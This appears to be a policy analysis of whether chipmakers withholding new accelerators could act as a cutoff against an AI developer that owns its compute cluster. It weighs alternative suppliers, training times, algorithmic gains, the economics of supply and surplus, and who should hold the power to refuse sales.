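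All of this concerns inference, and the record on training is more mixed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes part of Chinese developers' preference for Western chips to the unstable, poorly documented software for Chinese ones. It adds that they can still train on Chinese chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

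Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, has reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Missing software may be a temporary problem, since DeepSeek's engineers are now writing much of it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

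Volume is a bigger problem. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, but each is much weaker than a Rubin GPU. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. By Nvidia's specifications, one Rubin GPU has the computing power of almost nine H100s on the same measure, so the whole site equals about 9,200 Rubin GPUs. That is 18% of the example order, though the site draws slightly more power than all 695 Vera Rubin racks in the order. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, or about 16,000 Rubin GPUs, which is still only 32% of the order.

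Memory explains much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte will widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives the difference in total output:

- 2026: 73 × almost 3 = roughly 200 times
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times

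Huawei would halve the gap in two years and still be far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made 100 times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

### One foundry and three memory makers

All of these sellers except Huawei depend on nearly the same suppliers as Nvidia. TSMC makes the main dies for AMD's MI455X, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, and it would most likely make a new chip designed with Broadcom. These accelerators also need advanced packaging, mostly from TSMC, and HBM from the same three makers that supply Nvidia.

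Buying from AMD instead of Nvidia doesn't avoid the HBM4 shortage. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 50% more than a Rubin GPU, so 50,000 of them would need 21,600 terabytes instead of 14,400. If HBM4 is still the tightest limit on supply in 2027, it will restrict AMD at least as much as Nvidia.

Nvidia's refusal wouldn't reduce the world's supply of accelerators, however, because Nvidia would sell the 695 racks to somebody else. If that customer then bought less from AMD, AMD would have more to offer the refused developer. AMD wouldn't free up as many accelerators as Nvidia withheld, because the largest customers want more from both companies, but this is one reason a refusal by a single seller tends to delay a buyer rather than stop it.

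A refusal further up the supply chain would leave much less to buy, but it would be harder to aim at one developer.

| Who refuses | What the developer could still buy | Could the refusal single out one developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AMD GPUs, TPUs, a custom chip | yes, when Nvidia knows the final buyer |
| One memory maker | accelerators with memory from the other two | hardly ever |
| All three memory makers | mainly chips with Chinese memory | hardly ever |
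| TSMC | mainly chips from Samsung, Intel or Chinese factories | only if the developer has its own chip design |

TSMC sells wafers to AMD, and AMD's order doesn't identify the developers that will use the finished GPUs. To keep chips from one of them, TSMC would have to either stop supplying AMD, which would hurt all of AMD's customers, or make AMD promise not to serve that developer. That promise would work only if AMD and its server makers kept it. The memory makers face the same problem, and they would also have to act together, which could expose them to the antitrust claims discussed above.

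A custom chip is the exception because the developer, or its design partner, has to bring TSMC a new design, so TSMC can find out whose it is and decline to make it. The developer could then go to Samsung, which agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla, but adapting a TSMC design for Samsung's factories would probably take a year or more.

### TSMC's halts to Huawei and Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, and later had to stop supplying a customer whose chips had ended up with Huawei. The US Commerce Department prompted the first halt in May 2020, when it began requiring a license for foreign factories that used American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and ended shipments in mid-September, giving up a customer that had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. It seems very unlikely that TSMC would have done so by choice.

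Huawei used the four months before the deadline to stockpile chips. It then turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and in August 2023 released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. It had taken Huawei almost three years to launch a product with an advanced domestic processor, and by then TSMC was making 3-nanometer chips.

The Canadian research firm TechInsights set off the second halt in October 2024, when it took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. No government had yet ordered TSMC to drop Sophgo, although supplying Huawei without a license was already illegal. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping many advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity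 List.

Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report that it said proved this. Huawei kept the dies it already had. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported an estimate by government officials that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of them. A 910C contains two, so that was enough for about a million accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger runs on 910B and 910C chips, so some of those dies may be in use there.

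Huawei's case is good evidence that losing TSMC does lasting damage. Huawei had thousands of chip engineers and the support of the Chinese state, but six years after TSMC stopped making its chips, its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. TSMC's halt is not the only cause, because the United States also restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. A new cluster owner without Huawei's advantages would do much worse.

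Sophgo's case shows how little TSMC may know about where its chips go. Huawei was well known and had been off limits for four years, yet TSMC learned from outsiders that it had been making Huawei's dies. TSMC would have even more trouble noticing a lawful American developer that bought AMD racks through a server maker. Both halts also rested on export law, so they offer little reason to expect TSMC to refuse anyone because a training run is dangerous.

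### Which option comes first

The ranking below assumes that the refused developer orders in mid-December 2026, has a finished site and wants about as much computing power as 50,000 Rubin GPUs provide. For AMD, it allows 39 weeks until the first rack, 39 weeks for delivery and 12 weeks for connection and testing, because the developer's engineers would be new to the system. The wait for the first rack is a guess, since no quote for a large Helios order is public.

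| Rank | Option | First accelerators | Whole cluster | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMD Helios | September 2027 | September 2028 | AMD's limited output |
| 2 | Google TPUs, owned | autumn 2027 to 2029 | 2028 to 2030 | Google's consent |
| 3 | Custom chip | March to September 2029 | 2030 or later | design time and TSMC's consent |
| 4 | Huawei Ascend | no lawful date | more than five Horinger sites | US export rules |

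Trainium is not in the table because the developer couldn't own it. Rented Trainium or TPU capacity might be available sooner than any chip in the table, especially if the surplus of November 2026 continues, and a developer could use it while waiting for its own chips. Used and older accelerators could arrive even sooner, since their owners can generally resell them without asking Nvidia, but they are rarely available in lots near 50,000.

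If AMD agreed to sell, the cluster would start working about four months later than in the middle case for Vera Rubin. Google could probably supply a larger cluster than AMD, and its chips have a better training record, so it would be the better choice if it was willing to serve the developer. Ordering half from each would bring the last delivery forward, but the developer would have two smaller clusters with different software, and training one model across both would be very difficult.

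## Whether allocation works as a cutoff once a developer stops renting

A chipmaker can't close a cluster owner's account as a cloud provider can, but it can decline to sell the owner any more accelerators. That would work as a cutoff only if five premises are true:

1. The developer needs chips it does not yet have.
2. Few companies can supply them.
3. Those companies can tell who the final user is.
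4. They would refuse to sell, or a government would make them refuse.
5. The refusal takes effect before the harm.

All five have to hold at once. If each were independent and 80% likely, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%. But they are linked, since a surplus of chips weakens both the second and the fourth.

The argument applies to few developers so far. Until SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of its computing, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent.

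### What 50,000 accelerators can already train

The best reason to believe the first premise is that frontier developers never seem to have enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A developer whose rivals grow that fast will soon want more computing power than it owns.

It may still be able to train a dangerous model without more. The time a training run takes is:

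training time = operations needed ÷ (accelerators × operations per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real run achieves. Meta reached about 38% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to TrendForce, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. A Blackwell B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 50,000 would complete 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 26 days. The same number of Rubin GPUs would take about two weeks.

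That is enough to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of them used less than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and some used far less training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10^26. The last two rows of the table use his guesses.

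| Training run | Operations | Time on 50,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that Anthropic proposes for regulation | 10^25 | under 3 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 26 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 77 days |
| A larger model planned for 2027 (guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 386 days |

The last row supports the premise, because few developers would use a whole cluster for more than a year on one model. But the compute needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. Nesov guesses that methods introduced during 2026 cut it to about a third. If so, a new model as good as Fable 5 would again take 26 days.

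A commercial developer also can't use its whole cluster for one training run. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier found that most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a developer used half of its cluster for customers and three quarters of the rest for experiments, the remaining eighth would take nearly seven months to perform 10^26 operations. Such a company does need more chips, but a developer determined to build one particular model could turn its customers away and use the whole cluster.

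Hardware faults slow the run but don't prevent it. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's run, so this cluster would have one every hour. Engineers save the model's state every few minutes and restart from the last save after a failure. By Epoch AI's formula, the cluster would lose about 4% of its time if each save took 2.5 seconds. A five-minute restart every hour would take another 8%, so the run would last 29 days instead of 26.

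### Three years without a delivery

Suppose a developer has a finished cluster of 50,000 accelerators in December 2026 and nobody sells it any more accelerators. Over the next three years, some of its accelerators fail, better algorithms let the rest do more, and its rivals keep buying.

Data Center Dynamics reports that faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's run 148 times in 54 days, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each fault had permanently disabled one accelerator, Meta would have lost about 9% of the run's accelerators per year. The real loss is probably lower where an owner can still get repairs, which depend on spare parts and support rather than on allocation.

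For algorithms, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold per year. The same accelerators can therefore do the work of six times as many a year later. Multiplying the working stock by this gain gives effective compute:

- refused owner after t years = (0.91 × 6)^t
- growing rival after t years = (4 × 6)^t

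The rival here starts with an identical cluster, so both begin at 1. It uses the same algorithms and quadruples its accelerators every year, as OpenAI did.

| Years after refusal | Owner's working accelerators | Owner's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Owner's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 45,500 | 5.5 | 24 | 6 months |
| 2 | 41,400 | 30 | 576 | 11 months |
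| 3 | 37,700 | 163 | 13,800 | 17 months |

The owner starts to fall behind when the rival's next delivery arrives, and the gap grows by about five and a half months each year. After three years, the rival has 85 times as much effective compute as the owner. But the owner has 163 times as much as it started with, despite losing a quarter of its hardware. A model that took it 26 days to train in December 2026 would then take about four hours.

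Ho and colleagues also measure progress on a capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They estimate that a developer with fixed computing gains about 0.3 points per year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. After hardware losses, the refused owner would gain about 0.84 points in three years, or 80% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This figure comes from the same data as the sixfold estimate, so it illustrates the result but does not confirm it.

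Real rivals would start with much larger clusters. At 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU, the example cluster equals about 114,000 H100s, which would have made it the world's largest single site in autumn 2024. The record has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. Meta plans a site equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than 30 times the size of the example cluster. With Rubin GPUs, the example cluster would equal about 440,000 H100s, and Meta's site would still be eight times as large.

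### How much depends on algorithms

The result depends mostly on the sixfold estimate, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold per year. Hardware losses could also be much worse than 9%. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2% to 5% per month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. An owner that lost 5% of its accelerators every month and could repair none would have about 7,900 working after three years.

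| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute after three years, 9% lost per year | Effective compute after three years, 5% lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| threefold | 20 | 4 |
| sixfold | 163 | 34 |

To maintain its abilities, the owner needs algorithms to improve by only 10% per year at the lower rate of loss, or 85% at the higher one. Refusal would gradually reduce those abilities only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped or the owner could not benefit from it.

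The owner may benefit less than its rivals from new methods because leading developers keep many of theirs secret and the owner has fewer accelerators for experiments. Some methods also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a tiny training run and fourfold in one of 10^25 operations. An owner that can already perform 10^26 operations in a month is well placed to use today's methods, but it may gain less from those its rivals develop for runs 100 times larger. A threefold annual efficiency gain is therefore a sensible cautious assumption, and the owner's effective compute still grows 20 times under it.

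On the other side, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. The refused owner could use its own models for this research.

The accelerators will probably last long enough. SpaceDaily reports that critics of the industry's accounting expect AI chips to stay useful for two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. Goedecke points to Summit, an American supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and found no evidence that Summit had to replace them all. In Epoch AI's data on recent chip designs, the last frontier model trained on a design came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. The same gap would put the last frontier model trained on Rubin in mid-2030.

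Spare capacity is a more immediate problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that large systems need 5% to 20% more GPUs than their work requires, to cover failures. Epoch AI puts the need below 1%, but it assumes that replacements arrive within days, which an owner whom vendors refuse to supply can't count on. Keeping the spares Cui projects would leave 42,000 to 48,000 accelerators in use and lengthen the 26-day run to at most 31 days.

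### Falling behind and being stopped

A lag of 17 months may be enough if only the most advanced model in the world is dangerous, because a developer that has dropped out of the lead is no longer the main concern. But if any model above a certain level is dangerous, an owner that vendors refuse to supply will still reach that level later.

Suppose the dangerous level takes 100 times the effective compute of a 26-day run in December 2026. The growing rival reaches it in about 17 months and the refused owner in about 33. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the refused owner needs about four and a half years. Training for longer could shorten any of these waits, since a six-month run performs seven times as many operations as a 26-day run.

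A delay of 16 months or more could be valuable if governments or other developers used it to prepare defenses. Otherwise it would be worth little, because the owner would still get its cluster in the end.

Refusal might also stop the developer by driving it out of business. A company that sells access to its models loses customers when the models are a year out of date. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that chips may also become too expensive to run before they break, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. But this pressure works only on a developer that depends on income from the cluster. One backed by a government or a very rich owner can run old chips at a loss for years.

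### Finding another source, or another name

The second premise, that few companies can supply the chips, is stronger for new accelerators than for existing ones, though ownership of existing ones is also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

Much of this computing is still available to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's working stock, which was then equivalent to about 16 million H100s. That left at least 8 million for everyone else, or 70 times the example cluster. Even competitors supply each other. For example, xAI agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The supply of alternative chips is also growing. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more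 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Most existing chips are in clouds, though, so a developer refused by chipmakers would again be exposed to a cloud cutoff if it turned to those chips. The developer would have few other sources of compute if chipmakers and cloud providers both refused it, but if only one group did, it could still turn to the other.

On the third premise, the size of a frontier order helps the seller, because a buyer can't easily hide 695 racks or a site that needs 217 megawatts. But a developer that expects a refusal won't order in its own name. It can have another company buy the racks and then rent the whole site from that company. Sellers can also miscount, as Nvidia did when its count of Megaspeed's chips was wrong by 50,000.

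Ownership is also a poor guide to use. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is equivalent to more than 13 of the example clusters. Nvidia has better data on its deliveries than outside researchers, and it could probably identify a developer that orders tens of thousands of accelerators directly. It would be much less likely to notice a developer that acquired the same number through several intermediaries.

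### What a surplus changes

The strongest argument for the fourth premise is that Nvidia can afford to turn away one customer and that it blocked Megaspeed before any law required it to. But Nvidia's investments are a reason for doubt, because a developer it ought to refuse may well be one it partly owns. Dina reports that Nvidia took part in 129 venture deals in the year to November 2026, up from 49 in 2023. A government could force Nvidia to refuse such a developer, but it would probably need a new law to do so if the developer were American and acting lawfully.

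The state of the market matters here as well:

cost of refusing = profit on the refused order − profit on the sale that replaces it

In a shortage, Nvidia loses almost no money by refusing to sell to a developer, because another customer buys the racks at the same price. Nvidia can also blame the shortage instead of refusing openly.

In a surplus, no other customer would take the racks, so Nvidia would lose the gross profit on any order it refused. At a gross margin of 72%, that would be $3.9 billion to $4.5 billion on an order worth $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion. If Nvidia had already paid for parts it could not use elsewhere, it would lose nearly the full price. It could easily survive that loss, but its managers would have to explain the decision to shareholders.

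A seller also can't plausibly claim to lack capacity while brokers are offering unsold servers and rents are falling. It has to refuse the sale or set terms that plainly amount to a refusal, and the developer can take this to a court, a competition authority or a newspaper. The developer can also go to AMD, which would be looking for customers in the same weak market.

A surplus therefore makes refusal more expensive and less effective, but easier for outsiders to scrutinize. Nvidia could probably still quietly pass over a buyer of Vera Rubin racks through most of 2027. By late November 2026, it was already harder to quietly pass over a buyer that would accept Blackwell GPUs in smaller lots.

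### Three developers on the day of the refusal

The fifth premise is that refusal comes before the harm. Whether this holds depends on how much of the order has arrived. The table uses the middle case for an order placed in December 2026 and the same speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

| | Waiting for its first delivery | Half of its order delivered | Finished cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
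| Date of refusal | May 2027 | late October 2027 | May 2028 or later |
| Accelerators owned | 0 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | impossible on its own hardware | 51 days | 26 days |
| What the refusal withholds | the whole cluster | 25,000 accelerators | only later expansion |

The developer still waiting for its first delivery comes closest to being cut off, because it has a site but no accelerators. If it turned to AMD in May 2027 and waited as long as the earlier estimate for Helios, its cluster would be working in about February 2029, nine months later than with Nvidia. If Nvidia refused in December 2026 instead, the delay would be only about four months. A seller would therefore do the most damage by accepting the order and refusing just before delivery, though it might then have to pay for breaking the contract.

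The developer with half of its order can still perform 10^26 operations in 51 days. If algorithms improve sixfold per year, they make up for the missing half in less than five months. If they improve threefold, it takes about seven and a half months. Refusal at this stage sets back the developer's plans and removes the advantage it hoped to gain from the larger cluster.

A vendor's refusal to supply more hardware has no immediate effect on a developer with a finished cluster. The developer could still complete 14 runs of 10^26 operations in the following year. If the harm comes from a model it can train in a month, the refusal comes too late to prevent it, even if every other premise holds.

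The evidence that would justify a refusal also tends to come too late, because nobody can test a model until the developer has trained it, and by then the developer has the accelerators. backslashN sees a related problem in Plan A, a proposal to make advances in algorithms public, assuming governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs fewer chips than the plan's designers assumed, dangerous work could begin on smaller clusters that nobody monitors.

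A seller could respond by delivering in batches and checking the developer's conduct before each one. With nine equal monthly deliveries, the first 5,600 accelerators would need nearly eight months to perform 10^26 operations, which leaves the seller time to look at smaller models and safety tests. After the third delivery, the larger cluster could perform that many operations in 77 days. The seller can choose how large a cluster to risk, but it has to choose before it knows much about the developer's conduct.

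### Allocation compared with a cloud cutoff

| | Cloud cutoff | Refusal to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | within a day | from the next delivery; years for a finished cluster |
| Reach | everything the developer rents from that provider | new supply from that seller |
| Reversibility | the provider reopens the account if the machines are still free | the seller can resume sales but can't recover lost months or delivered chips |
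| Visibility | obvious to the developer at once | in a shortage, easy to mistake for a delay |

The most important difference is that a cloud cutoff interrupts a developer's current training run and takes down the models it is serving to customers, while a refusal to sell does neither. Somebody would have to disable the hardware, cut the power or enter the building to have the same effect on a developer that owns its cluster.

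A cloud cutoff also works better than withholding allocation when it is unclear whether anything is wrong. If a provider suspends a developer for ten days to investigate and finds nothing wrong, the developer loses ten days. Withholding new hardware for ten days wouldn't affect the owner of a finished cluster, so it would be no use in an emergency. But it could delay a developer near the front of the queue by several months if its racks went to another buyer in the meantime.

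Supplying the wrong developer is a harder mistake for a chipmaker to correct than for a cloud provider. A provider that wrongly leaves a customer's account open can close it the next day, but a chipmaker can no longer withhold 50,000 accelerators once it has delivered them.

A developer that moves gradually from rented to owned accelerators faces pressure for a time from both the provider it rents from and the seller it buys from. It is most vulnerable if it gives up its rented machines before its own arrive. After that, each delivery reduces the pressure any seller or provider can apply.

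### Who should hold this power

Even if all five premises were true, many people would object to letting a private company decide who may develop AI. Nvidia could use that power to punish buyers of rival chips, as critics already accuse it of doing, or to hold back developers that compete with companies it has invested in. An executive could also use it against a developer over a personal grudge, and Nvidia would not have to explain the decision.

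Supporters can answer that a law could govern the power to refuse sales. Legislators could specify who may order a refusal and on what evidence, require written reasons, set an end date and give the developer an appeal. The law could also bind every seller. That would strengthen the second and fourth premises, because the refused developer could not buy from AMD instead and Nvidia would not lose the sale to a competitor.

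Such a law would need a test for deciding which developers are dangerous, and the obvious tests work poorly for cluster owners. One is a limit on training computation, which is easy to write down. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. The example cluster exceeds 10^25 operations in less than three days, so the lower threshold would cover almost any new cluster owner, whether careful or reckless.

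Another possibility is to measure the models. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A law could make deliveries conditional on keeping that promise. But Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make its models considerably more dangerous while staying within the limits.

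A government could misuse the power too, for example by denying chips to a company whose owner had criticized it. Courts and published reasons give more protection against this than a developer has against Nvidia's private judgment, but they take time, and deliveries might continue while a case was pending. Even a well-designed law about sales would govern only new supply. To stop a developer that already had its 50,000 accelerators, the government would need separate authority to inspect the data center and order the owner to switch them off.
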